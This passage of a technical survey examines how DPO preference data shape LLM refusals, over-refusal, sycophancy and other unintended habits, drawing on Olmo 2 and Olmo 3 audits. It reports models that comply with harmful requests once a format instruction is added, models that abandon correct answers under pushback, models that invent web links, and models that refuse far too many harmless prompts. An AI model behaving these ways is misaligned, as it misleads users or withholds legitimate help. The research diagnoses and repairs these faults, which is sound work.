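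Better recall is unlikely to explain the SimpleQA gain, because the final 7B model answered only 3.3% of the questions without tools. Pairs about science or general chat may have taught the models to read search results more carefully or to give clearer final answers. BFCL depends more on choosing the right function and arguments, which could be why its score barely changed. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

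They also do not show that tool-use pairs would have raised the BFCL score. The 7B model had room to improve, since Qwen3 8B scored 60.2, but SFT may already have taught it most of what such pairs could add. Some SFT examples covered refusals when the tools or information were inadequate. The team's published comparisons of preference datasets leave out all three tool-use tests.

A developer could settle the question by training the same SFT model on two preference sets of equal size, one with some pairs replaced by tool-use pairs, and repeating each run several times. A third set with the same tool-use prompts but ordinary chat-style judgements would show whether the prompts or the comparisons caused any difference. The tests would need separate scores for correct calls, follow-up questions and cases where no tool fits, because an overall BFCL score could stay the same while one of these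 improved and another got worse.

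## Pairs that teach when to refuse

A model can comply with a request it should refuse, or refuse a harmless request that resembles a harmful one (over-refusal). Training against one mistake tends to increase the other, so developers need pairs that cover both. The table gives invented examples.

| Prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| How can I secretly read my partner's messages? | Declines and explains why | Gives instructions |
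| How do I kill a program that has frozen? | Gives the command | Declines to help with killing |
| Write a scene in which a hacker explains how to read a partner's messages | Writes the scene without a usable method | Puts a usable method in the dialogue |
| Write a scene in which a detective explains how she caught a poisoner | Writes the scene | Declines to write about poison |

If the refusal is the preferred response in every pair, a model can fit the dataset by always preferring refusals, without using the prompt. If half the pairs instead have a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous and a helpful answer as the preferred response, that rule is right only half the time, and the model has to use the prompt. Ordinary chat pairs also reward helpful answers, but few of their prompts sound dangerous, so a model could fit both them and the refusal pairs by refusing whenever the prompt contains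 a word such as "kill".

Tests also need both harmful and harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would look safe if tested only on harmful ones, as *DOG-DPO* (2026) points out. *Olmo 3* reports results on WildJailbreak's test, which disguises its requests with tricks such as elaborate framing. The 70-billion-parameter K2-V2 Instruct refused 99.6% of the harmful prompts but also about 94% of the harmless ones. A single test of over-refusal can miss such a severe case. The same model scored 87.9 on XSTest, a common test with 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound similar, only slightly below most other models.

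### When helpful and harmless data conflict

In the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the preferred response is the one that better answers the request, while in the harmlessness half it is often the one that declines. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on one half did much worse than chance on the other, so these models had learned something close to the opposite of the other half's rule.

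Training on both halves largely resolved the conflict, producing models that were very helpful and much less harmful than models trained only on the helpful half. From the combined data, a model could learn to distinguish between kinds of request, which it could not learn from either half alone.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) had annotators rank each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Each answer also had a label for whether it was harmful. In one example, the prompt asks how to commit serious violence. The more complete answer ranks higher for helpfulness but lower for harmlessness, so a single preference label could not record both rankings.

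Some later datasets went back to a single label and left harmlessness out of it. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), GPT-4o rated the answers for Olmo 2's preference data on helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, and the answer with the highest average was chosen. If a user asked for something harmful in at most 50 words, a polite refusal might get 5 for truthfulness and honesty but 1 for helpfulness and instruction following, an average of 3. A compliant answer with 4 for truthfulness and honesty and 5 for the other two would average 4.5, so it would be chosen over the refusal.

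The Olmo 2 team did not aim to teach refusal during preference tuning. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) notes that no source in the 1-billion-parameter model's preference mix is labelled as safety data. However, some pairs reuse safety prompts from SFT, and the judge rated the answers to those prompts the same way as any others.

### Safety prompts in Olmo 3

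Olmo 3's preference data include safety prompts from three sources. WildJailbreak contains disguised requests, some harmful and some harmless. WildGuardMix combines synthetic attacks with prompts from real users. CoCoNot, by far the smallest, also covers requests unrelated to safety, such as questions based on a false assumption.

The chosen answer to a safety prompt can be the less safe one. The Olmo 3 team labelled safety pairs the same way as the rest, by model size or with a judge that used UltraFeedback's instructions, which don't include a rating for harmlessness. If the larger model complies with a disguised harmful request and the smaller one refuses, the size rule marks compliance as chosen. Geng and colleagues saw a similar problem when their larger Qwen model resisted jailbreaks less well than the smaller one.

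The effect of safety prompts on other skills is also unclear. When the team removed them from a test mixture, the average on nine general tests fell from 54.3 to 51.0, and a coding score fell from 68.5 to 51.0. Refusals are unlikely to teach programming, though, and removing the instruction-following prompts lowered both scores even more. In SFT experiments on an earlier Olmo model, adding safety data to a base mixture lowered the general average from 29.0 to 27.0. The published results of these experiments do not include safety scores, so they do not show how the safety data affected safety.

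### More safety data, or different safety data

The clearest evidence on the share of safety data comes from fine-tuning on single answers, not preference pairs. *DataRx* (2026) mixed different amounts of safety data into training on school mathematics problems, using three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests. But a larger share of safety data from the BeaverTails dataset made models less safe, perhaps because some of the examples were noisy or of low quality.

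The kind of harmless data also matters. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), adding harmless prompts with dangerous-looking wording to refusal-only training data reduced both over-refusal and unsafe answers. Adding ordinary helpful answers as well reduced over-refusal further, but led to more unsafe answers than adding the lookalike prompts alone. This supports using pairs like the frozen program in the first table, since lookalike prompts teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, while general helpfulness data mostly push it towards complying.

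DPO can make a model refuse too often. *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that, with pairs selected by standard sampling, safety reached 100% while accuracy on an over-refusal test fell as low as 51.82%. More carefully built pairs gave a better balance between the two.

*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) found a different trade-off in Hausa. DPO after SFT cut false refusals to 11%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt, but 94–95% of its refusals were of low linguistic quality. After SFT alone, 32–45% of the responses to harmful prompts were of medium or high quality. DPO trains the model to make a refusal more likely than the harmful answer, and the Hausa pairs did not train it to favor fluent refusals over clumsy ones.

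The wording of refusals in training data can also affect how often a model refuses harmless requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared SFT on safety answers that contained a refusal statement, the reasons for refusing, or both. Models trained only on reasons refused fewer harmless requests at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. A stock phrase such as "I can't help with that" fits any prompt, whereas a reason has to refer to the request. The study did not test preference pairs, but the result suggests that chosen answers should explain the specific problem with the request.

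*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's move to safety training that focuses on whether the answer itself is safe, which leaves room for partial help. The older method, refusal training, treated safety as a choice between complying and refusing. OpenAI used refusal training for o3 and the newer method for GPT-5 Thinking. It also compared the methods on two versions of a smaller model, keeping the amount of safety training and all other data the same. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the training data are private.

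### Who should write the refusals

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, kept the prompts fixed and varied who wrote the answers. They first ran SFT on six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using general and safety data, then trained each model with DPO on answers to the same 10,000 safety prompts. GPT-4o rated the trained models' answers to 100 harmful requests, and the table shows how many answers received the most harmful rating.

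| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average for six models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22% | 4–39% |
| Chosen by people in the original dataset | Rejected by people in the original dataset | 26% | 4–41% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28% | 3–45% |
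| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | The model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| Chosen by people in the original dataset | The model's own | 57% | 31–69% |

The last three rows have the worst results. In these rows, an answer's source reveals its label, as it does when the same two models write every pair. With GPT-4o's answers, the DPO loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple classifier separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost perfectly. The models probably learned to recognize another writer's style rather than what made an answer safe.

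Wang, Chen and colleagues could not identify the feature responsible. In one of the bad settings, 51% of answers were harmful. The share was 49% when they matched the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, 60% when they cleaned up the formatting, and 53% when they matched the answers' relevance.

The study did not measure over-refusal, so part of the advantage of a model's own answers could come from refusing more of everything. A cruder measure, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, provides some evidence against this. It flagged 54% of the answers from models trained on their own output, so many of these models' safer answers were not standard refusals. The study also reports that the source of the answers made little difference to general skills, but this result comes from separate training on UltraFeedback prompts and does not show how the safety pairs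 affected those skills.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared human-written refusals with refusals that the SFT model wrote when a system prompt told it to refuse. Both kinds were paired with the SFT model's usual response as the rejected answer. The developers of this small language model made a similar decision, adopting the model's own refusals.

But using a model's own answers does not always work. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to make a 1-billion-parameter Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests. The first used pairs extracted from an existing dataset, the second paired good refusals with harmful answers the model had given, and the third used about 28,400 pairs made by others. In the second attempt, training appeared to succeed, since the model ranked nearly all the pairs correctly and the margin reached 1.0, but its answers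 did not change, even on prompts from the training set.

The DPO formula shows how this can happen. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1.0 means that training has made the refusal about 22,000 times more likely relative to the harmful answer. A refusal that started out a million times less likely than the harmful answer is still about 45 times less likely after training. SFT can raise the probability of refusals directly, which may be why DPO worked better on Wang, Chen and colleagues' models, which had already been through SFT on 50,000 safety examples.

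### How DPO undid some of Olmo 2's refusals

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced an accidental safety failure in Olmo 2 7B to individual preference pairs. After SFT, the model refused certain harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused them on their own, but it often complied when the user added a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. For one request to spread false information, the SFT model complied in none of 100 attempts and the DPO model in 95.

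Xiao and Aranguri found 120 prompts of this kind in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They generated 100 answers to each and had GPT-5-mini score them. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply between SFT and DPO, and the effect was stronger in Olmo 2 32B.

To find the pairs responsible, they compared the change in the model's behaviour with the difference between the two answers in each pair. They measured both using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text.

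1. Grok 4 wrote 8,000 harmful requests, and the researchers added format instructions to them. They kept the 150 for which only the DPO model gave a harmful answer, and only when the format instruction was present.
2. For each of these, they ran the DPO model's harmful answer and the SFT model's refusal through the SFT model, and averaged the activations over each answer. Subtracting the refusal's average from the harmful answer's gives a list of numbers, or vector. The average of the 150 vectors is the probe, v.
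3. For each preference pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's average activations from the chosen answer's to get a second vector, d.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, v · d / (|v| |d|), which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Adding the probe to the SFT model's activations during generation made the model comply with harmful requests that had a format instruction, but had almost no effect on the same requests without one. The probe had therefore captured this failure rather than harmfulness in general.

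In the highest-ranked pairs, the prompt asked for sexual, degrading or otherwise offensive content, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. The chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the training data and reran DPO starting from the SFT model.

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful answers | Reported side effects |
|---|---|---|
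| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more over-refusal |
| Swap the labels on those 30,000 pairs | 78% | Slightly more over-refusal and slightly lower GSM8K scores |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four generator models | 84% | No significant change on GSM8K |

Swapping a pair's labels worked better than removing the pair because it teaches the model the opposite preference, while removal only takes away a bad example. Swapping is also riskier, because some of the 30,000 pairs probably had little to do with safety, and reversing those teaches the model to prefer worse answers, which could be why the mathematics scores fell. The study's main text says filtering did not worsen over-refusal on XSTest, but its appendix reports a slight increase, so the safer model may have become a little too cautious.

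The 84% figure is not directly comparable with the other two. Twenty models wrote the answers, so if they had all contributed equally, removing four would affect about 37% of the pairs, or roughly 140,000. Each ranking method also gave a different set of four models. The best set came from a variant of the probe that compared each pair with the 150 vectors separately and used the closest match.

Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking the pairs. One used GPT-5-mini to score how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one. The other, adapted from a method called LESS, used gradients to estimate each pair's influence on the harmful behaviour. The probe produced the largest reduction overall, but the other two did better when only a few pairs were removed.

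Ranking the full dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 does not include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, two models each answered 8,000 requests 100 times with the format instruction and 100 times without it, which meant generating and scoring about 3.2 million answers. A developer who already had examples of the failure could skip most of that work. The method also depends on knowing which failure to look for.

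Xiao and Aranguri describe many of the highest-ranked pairs as apparently mislabelled, but the labels may have been right by the judge's criteria, since a refusal is unhelpful and ignores the format instruction. Some other errors favoured refusal. In one of the lowest-ranked pairs, the user requested a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and the chosen answer refused while the rejected one complied. Such pairs teach over-refusal, and they would remain if a developer removed only the pairs that favour compliance.

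This does not fully explain why a word limit makes the model comply. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a possible reason. It found that training datasets contain accidental links between format and content, which developers often miss but models learn. If the preferred answer to nearly every prompt with format instructions follows them, a model may learn to comply whenever it sees such instructions, whatever else the request contains.

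### What Olmo 3's safety average hides

The Olmo 2 failure barely showed in the model's overall safety score, which fell from 94.6 after SFT to 93.7 after DPO. Olmo 3's average seems similarly stable at 7 billion parameters but falls moderately at 32 billion. The table gives the Instruct models' scores on the six tests that make up the average, with WildJailbreak's two halves shown separately. Higher scores are better on every test.

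| Test | 7B, SFT | 7B, DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 87.7 | 94.3 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| DoAnythingNow | 90.0 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 84.9 |
| TrustLLM | 84.8 | 85.2 | 91.3 | 86.0 |
| WildGuard | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.9 | 98.3 |
| XSTest | 91.3 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 95.1 |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | 80.9 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 51.5 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 88.1 | 96.4 | 86.9 | 99.6 |
| Average | 89.5 | 89.9 | 92.1 | 88.9 |

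After DPO, the 32-billion-parameter model refused about half of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts, down from 83.5%. The harmful and harmless halves of WildJailbreak each count for one twelfth of the average, so this 32-point fall lowered the average by only 2.7 points, and the improvement on harmless prompts added back 1.1. For the 7-billion-parameter model, scores on the two halves changed by 8.4 and 8.3 points in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. The average can therefore stay the same while a model makes more errors of one kind and fewer of the other.

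The chosen answers may explain part of this shift. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of them, refused only 25.7% of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts and answered 99.3% of the harmless ones. Both Olmo models moved towards these figures after DPO. But they also improved on HarmBench, where Qwen3 32B scored 77.3, so they were not simply copying its behaviour. RLVR restored only part of the larger model's resistance, raising it from 51.5 to 60.5, while the smaller model's fell further, to 69.1.

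Separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts would reveal this trade, but they could still miss a failure as specific as Olmo 2's. Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find problems without knowing what to look for. They took random user prompts, measured how the model's answers changed after DPO, and grouped the prompts with preference pairs that pointed in a similar direction. In one group, the model complied with harmful requests more often after DPO. Only some of these requests had format instructions, and Xiao and Aranguri do not claim that the method would have found the format failure by itself. Goodfire's *predictive data debugging*, a later audit, found that DPO on Dolci also weakened resistance to certain harmful requests.

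## Behaviours that the data teach unintentionally

Models have learned several behaviours from preference data by accident, including Olmo 2's loss of refusals. Some come from a small number of pairs, which a developer can find and remove, while others come from slight differences across most of the dataset.

Researchers have found both kinds in Dolci Instruct DPO. The Allen Institute (Ai2) publishes the answers in this dataset and the Olmo models saved between training stages, so outsiders can compare what the pairs contain with what the models learned.

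### Describing answers with a sparse autoencoder

At each layer, Llama 3.1 8B represents every token as a list of 4,096 activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model mixes many concepts together in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that separates the mixture. It converts the activations h into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then rebuilds the activations from those features:

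f = max(0, W₁h + b), ĥ = W₂f + c.

Training an SAE reduces the squared error between h and ĥ while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Each feature therefore tends to specialize, for example in refusals or tables. Researchers name a feature by having a language model read passages that activate the feature. The name is a guess from those examples, so it can be wrong.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used this method to predict what a model would learn from Dolci. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data, then trained an SAE on the activations of the resulting model. Their main analysis has five steps:

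1. The SFT model processes both answers in each pair, and the SAE shows which features are active in each answer.
2. A clustering program groups features that tend to be active together.
3. The program also sorts the pairs into 512 groups with similar content, ignoring which answer is the chosen one.
4. For each pair, a feature counts as +1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The average over a cluster of features is the pair's score for that cluster.
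5. For each group of pairs, the researchers subtract the average score outside the group from the average score inside it.

Suppose the refusal features have an average score of −0.30 in pairs about illegal drugs and −0.05 in all other pairs. The difference is −0.25, so the drug pairs discourage refusal more than the rest of the dataset. The subtraction matters because chosen answers are often longer, which makes many features more common in them regardless of the subject. Bhalla and colleagues kept only differences that had the same sign in both halves of the data.

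A second analysis groups similar prompts and checks for features that are unusually common in their chosen answers. This helps reveal faults that appear only on one subject.

### Predictions and actual changes

Bhalla and colleagues then trained the model with DPO and compared its answers before and after. The predictions from the main analysis accounted for about 90% of the variation between clusters in how features actually changed (R² = 0.9). For the prompt-based analysis, R² was 0.58. Many of its prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, so their effects are harder to detect.

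The researchers measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the high figure is weak evidence of how the model behaves on new prompts. They tested new prompts separately for a few behaviours. The same SAE also supplied both the predictions and the measurements, so any behaviour for which it has no feature is missing from both.

One unintended behaviour was compliance with harmful requests, which became more common after DPO. In some of the preference pairs responsible, the user presents the request as fiction, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses. The researchers found four narrower behaviours through the prompt-based analysis. The table shows the results on 100 test prompts for each behaviour, including the best result from each kind of repair they tried.

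| Behaviour | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | DPO with pairs removed | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing links | Links that did not work | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Praising nonsense physics | Praise for the user, from 1 to 7 | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |
| Writing an odd kind of fan fiction | Average score for seven typical elements | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 | – |
| Recognizing benchmarks | Share identified from a description | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |

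The model invented links when users asked for resources on sensitive subjects, such as the stigma of unemployment. Chosen answers in Dolci often give specific web addresses, while the rejected ones name organizations in general terms, so the model learned to give addresses but not to make sure they were real.

The physics prompts in the test contained fake equations. In Dolci, one chosen answer calls the concern of a user confused about photons "profoundly valid", while the rejected answer only gives a definition. The fan fiction is about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The chosen answers contain the scene in detail, and the rejected answers are refusals.

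The benchmark pairs contain answers to questions about which dataset would suit a research idea. In the published examples, both answers name the same dataset, but only the chosen answer explains why it is suitable. Bhalla and colleagues worry that test scores will be unreliable if a model recognizes benchmarks. However, a model may be able to name a benchmark without having learned its answers.

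The researchers also deliberately introduced a fault. They had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite about 5% of the SFT answers and write new pairs for about 5% of the preference prompts, putting the word "goblin" in the rewritten SFT answers and in the chosen answer of each new pair. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated benchmark questions. Four repairs greatly reduced these mentions. One added a request for goblins to the training prompts, so that the model would associate goblins with the request and not with good answers in general.

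The goblin test is better evidence that the researchers' method can fix a fault than that it can find one. In the paper, they built their goblin detector from separate examples made for that purpose, so they already knew what to look for. Goodfire, the company behind the research, nevertheless presents the test as evidence of both.

Goodfire has a financial interest in these results because it is building the method into Silico, its commercial platform for model developers. It has put its groups of Dolci pairs online in a public viewer, so anyone can check some of the results.

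### Removing pairs or changing their weight

To repair the weakened safeguards, Bhalla and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much more of a refusal the rejected answer was than the chosen one. They removed the top 5%, about 13,000 pairs in Dolci, and ran DPO again.

Their other main repair, reward shaping, keeps every pair but changes how much it counts. It adds an offset to the DPO margin m:

loss = −log σ(m + λd).

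Here d measures how much more the chosen answer shows the unwanted behaviour than the rejected one does, and λ sets the strength of the repair. At the start of training, m is 0. If λ is 2 and d is 1, the offset alone gives the chosen answer an 88% chance of being preferred, so the pair's weight in the update falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If d is −1, the weight rises to 0.88. The model therefore learns less from pairs that reward the behaviour and more from pairs that penalize it.

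The table shows the average rate of harmful answers on several safety tests. The Tülu model was trained on its own preference mixture, and the others were trained on Dolci.

| Model | SFT | DPO | DPO without 5% of the pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
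| Tülu 3 70B | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Removing 5% of the pairs undid the damage in all four models, and three of them became safer than they were after SFT. General test scores stayed within about a point of those after ordinary DPO. Reward shaping lowered the harmful rate further but made the models more cautious. The Llama model answered 84% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts after reward shaping, compared with 96% after filtering and 99% after ordinary DPO. For the two smaller models, the reported results are the best from several settings, so they may be slightly optimistic.

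The same repairs did little for the narrower behaviours. Removing 9,732 pairs with web addresses in the chosen answer cut the number of invented links only from 412 to 354. By the researchers' analysis, this was the only statistically reliable improvement among the four behaviours. After they removed the whole group of fan fiction prompts, about 0.3% of the data, the score was slightly higher, at 3.91.

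One reason is that the preference pairs were not the only source. Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger group of similar fan fiction in the SFT data, which filtering the preference data does not remove. Pairs on other subjects can also reward a related habit. If chosen answers throughout Dolci tend to have more specific detail, a model could keep inventing links after the pairs with links are removed.

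Correcting one habit can also change others. Attempts to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, usually made the model use fewer tables and emojis as well. Using single SAE features affected the other habits less, but it also reduced the targeted habit less.

Reward shaping worked well on a small subset when the researchers could clearly define the subset and the behaviour. They used it to encourage a poetic style in about 6,400 creative-writing pairs, 2.4% of Dolci. The model's stories and poems improved by 40 points on a rating scale based on a judge model's comparisons, and its answers to other prompts hardly changed.

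### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Blank and colleagues could not trace the sycophancy they found in Olmo 3 to any particular preference pairs. They tested how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly and 11 objections, such as "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." None of the objections suggested a different answer.

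Olmo 3 7B changed its answer after an objection 12% of the time after SFT, 32% after DPO on the full Dolci set and 33% after RLVR. The rate depended heavily on how the objection was worded. One objection never changed the answer after SFT or DPO, while another changed it 65% of the time after SFT and 92% after DPO.

Blank and colleagues looked for pairs that taught this behaviour directly and found none. Only 4% of Dolci's pairs have more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs. In those 11, the user usually asks the model to add something it missed, both answers add it, and the chosen one is just better written.

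A judge model rated how far each answer in Dolci agreed with the user. In pairs where only one answer endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. User votes can teach sycophancy by rewarding it directly, but Dolci's visible content mostly rewards correcting the user.

The effect depended on which models wrote the answers. Blank and colleagues had 15 pairs of models answer the same Dolci prompts, then ran DPO on each set. The rate at which the trained model gave in rose with log(s⁺/s⁻), where s⁺ is the rate for the model that wrote the chosen answers and s⁻ the rate for the model that wrote the rejected ones (R² = 0.76). The table shows eight of the 15 pairs, for a starting model that gave in 12.5% of the time.

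| Writer of chosen answers (its rate) | Writer of rejected answers (its rate) | Log-ratio | Trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.9 | 15.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 0.2 | 6.6% |
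| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| Olmo 2 32B (27.1%) | Olmo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The first row is the combination that the Olmo 3 team used for about half of Dolci. (The paper's main text gives 35% for this row instead of 38.1%.) The trained model gave in nearly three times as often as Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers, so it did more than copy that model. Qwen3 32B gives in about 22 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and the trained model apparently learned this difference from answers in which neither model gave in.

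The log-ratio does not explain everything. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, so preferring the 14B model's answers should have made the trained model less sycophantic. Instead, the trained model's sycophancy rate doubled to 24.5%, and swapping the labels lowered it to 6.6%. Another difference between larger and smaller models may contribute. Size is not a full explanation either, because preferring the larger Olmo 2 model's answers left the rate almost unchanged.

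The result is not specific to DPO. Six related methods that also learn from both good and bad answers raised the rate to about the same level or higher.

The prompts do not explain the increase either. Tülu 3's original preference data, which used many generators and a judge, lowered the Tülu 3 8B model's rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with those of Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%. All of the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones.

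### Why two audits of Dolci disagree about sycophancy

Bhalla and colleagues also tested for sycophancy and found that DPO on Dolci barely changed it. But when Blank and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on Dolci, its sycophancy rate rose from 11.4% to 28.6%. The different starting models are unlikely to explain the discrepancy, since both were based on Llama 3.1 8B.

Differences between the tests explain more of the disagreement. Bhalla's score is an average of 15 tasks. Eight concern advice and moral judgements about personal situations, three concern opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, and four come from a general sycophancy test. Only one of these four involves asking the model whether it is sure of its answer, which is close to what Blank measured. If the score on that task rose by 19 points and the other 14 stayed the same, the average would rise by only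 1.3 points.

Some kinds of sycophancy were also too common before DPO to increase much. When Blank's objections named a specific wrong answer, the Olmo model gave in 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. A test made up of such objections would have shown no increase. Bhalla and colleagues likewise report that their model scored high on sycophancy before DPO.

Differences in training may also have mattered. Bhalla and colleagues usually used a tenth of Blank's learning rate in the DPO runs for which they list one, so their model may have changed less. The closest comparison would be the score on the one similar task before and after DPO.

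The praise for nonsense physics is flattery, and it does not show whether a model will also give up a correct answer. Research on models' internal activations has found that the two behaviours are largely separate, so a dataset could increase one without the other.

### When removing pairs can work

Removing pairs worked for the safeguards because the fault was visible in individual pairs, where one answer complied and the other refused. The pairs could therefore be ranked by the difference between their answers' refusal scores. Olmo 2's lost refusals were similar, and a probe from Goodfire identified many of the pairs that caused them.

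Blank and colleagues tried the same kind of probe on sycophancy and removed up to 60,000 pairs, but the rate of sycophancy did not fall. They also tried to select the 25,000 most sycophantic pairs from the half of Dolci written by the two Qwen3 models, ranking pairs by how much an instruction to yield to social pressure favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. With Olmo 3's training settings, a model trained on these pairs gave in to social pressure no more often than one trained on 25,000 random pairs. The selection method worked on an older preference mixture, Tülu 2.5, so its failure on Dolci was probably due to the data.

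Training on random subsets of the Qwen3 pairs suggests why filtering failed.

| Random pairs used for DPO | Rate of giving in |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Dolci contains about 125,000 such pairs. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been among them, about 65,000 would have remained, enough for a rate of roughly 30%. A filter could do better only if some pairs contributed much more than others and the filter could identify them. Neither of the two methods that Blank and colleagues tried did better, but these experiments do not rule out a filter that could.

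Olmo 3's broader values may also come from the dataset as a whole. In July 2026, researchers tested the 7B Instruct model after each training stage on about 44,000 queries, each involving a choice between two values. SFT moved the model towards values associated with safety, DPO moved it away from them again, and RLVR changed little.

The researchers then tried to predict such changes from the average difference in activations between chosen and rejected answers. They had some success, and 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as all of it. This would be unlikely if a few unusual pairs were responsible. However, a model expresses many of the safety values by refusing, so the test may partly have measured a single change in how often the model refused. The researchers considered their prediction results somewhat inconclusive.

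A fault is therefore more likely to come from a few examples if the two answers in each pair visibly differ in the unwanted behaviour and the prompts have something in common. It is more likely to come from the whole dataset if it depends on which models wrote the answers and appears in situations that the data do not contain. The invented links and the fan fiction are intermediate cases, because the pairs show the behaviour clearly but other data also encourage it.

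Developers can look for the source of an unintended behaviour by retraining on random subsets of different sizes. If half the data produces nearly as much of the behaviour as all of it, removing a few thousand pairs is unlikely to help. Developers can also keep the prompts and have different models write the answers. If the behaviour then changes sharply, as it did with Tülu 3's prompts, the models that wrote the answers are the likely cause.

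When a fault comes from the models that generate the responses, Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models that show it at similar rates, or using a judge and a large pool of models. Training only on Dolci's judged pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 21%, compared with 32% for the full dataset. But the Olmo 3 team got its best general test scores by combining judged and unjudged pairs.

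## Choosing the proportions and size of a mixture

A developer with several sources of preference pairs has to decide what share of the mixture each should supply and how many pairs to use in total. No reliable formula exists for either choice, so developers mostly train a model on each candidate mixture and compare test scores. These comparisons can mislead if the mixtures also differ in size or work best with different training settings.

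### Five datasets under the same settings

Djuhera and colleagues trained eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five public datasets. They gave the trained models 14 tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, mathematics, code and the ability to follow exact instructions. Each model had the same DPO settings for every dataset. The table shows the average scores of two models that had both had SFT on Tülu 3's data. An update is one adjustment of the model, based on a batch of 128 pairs.

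| Preference data | Pairs | Updates | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 272,898 | About 2,130 | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| ORPO mix | 44,218 | About 350 | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | About 60,000 | About 470 | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 | About 430 | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 | About 80 | 50.4 | 57.0 |

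The Tülu 3 mixture came first for all eight models. The order below it is less certain because, for the six models not in the table, the paper's summary and detailed results differ on which scores belong to the ORPO mix and which to UltraFeedback.

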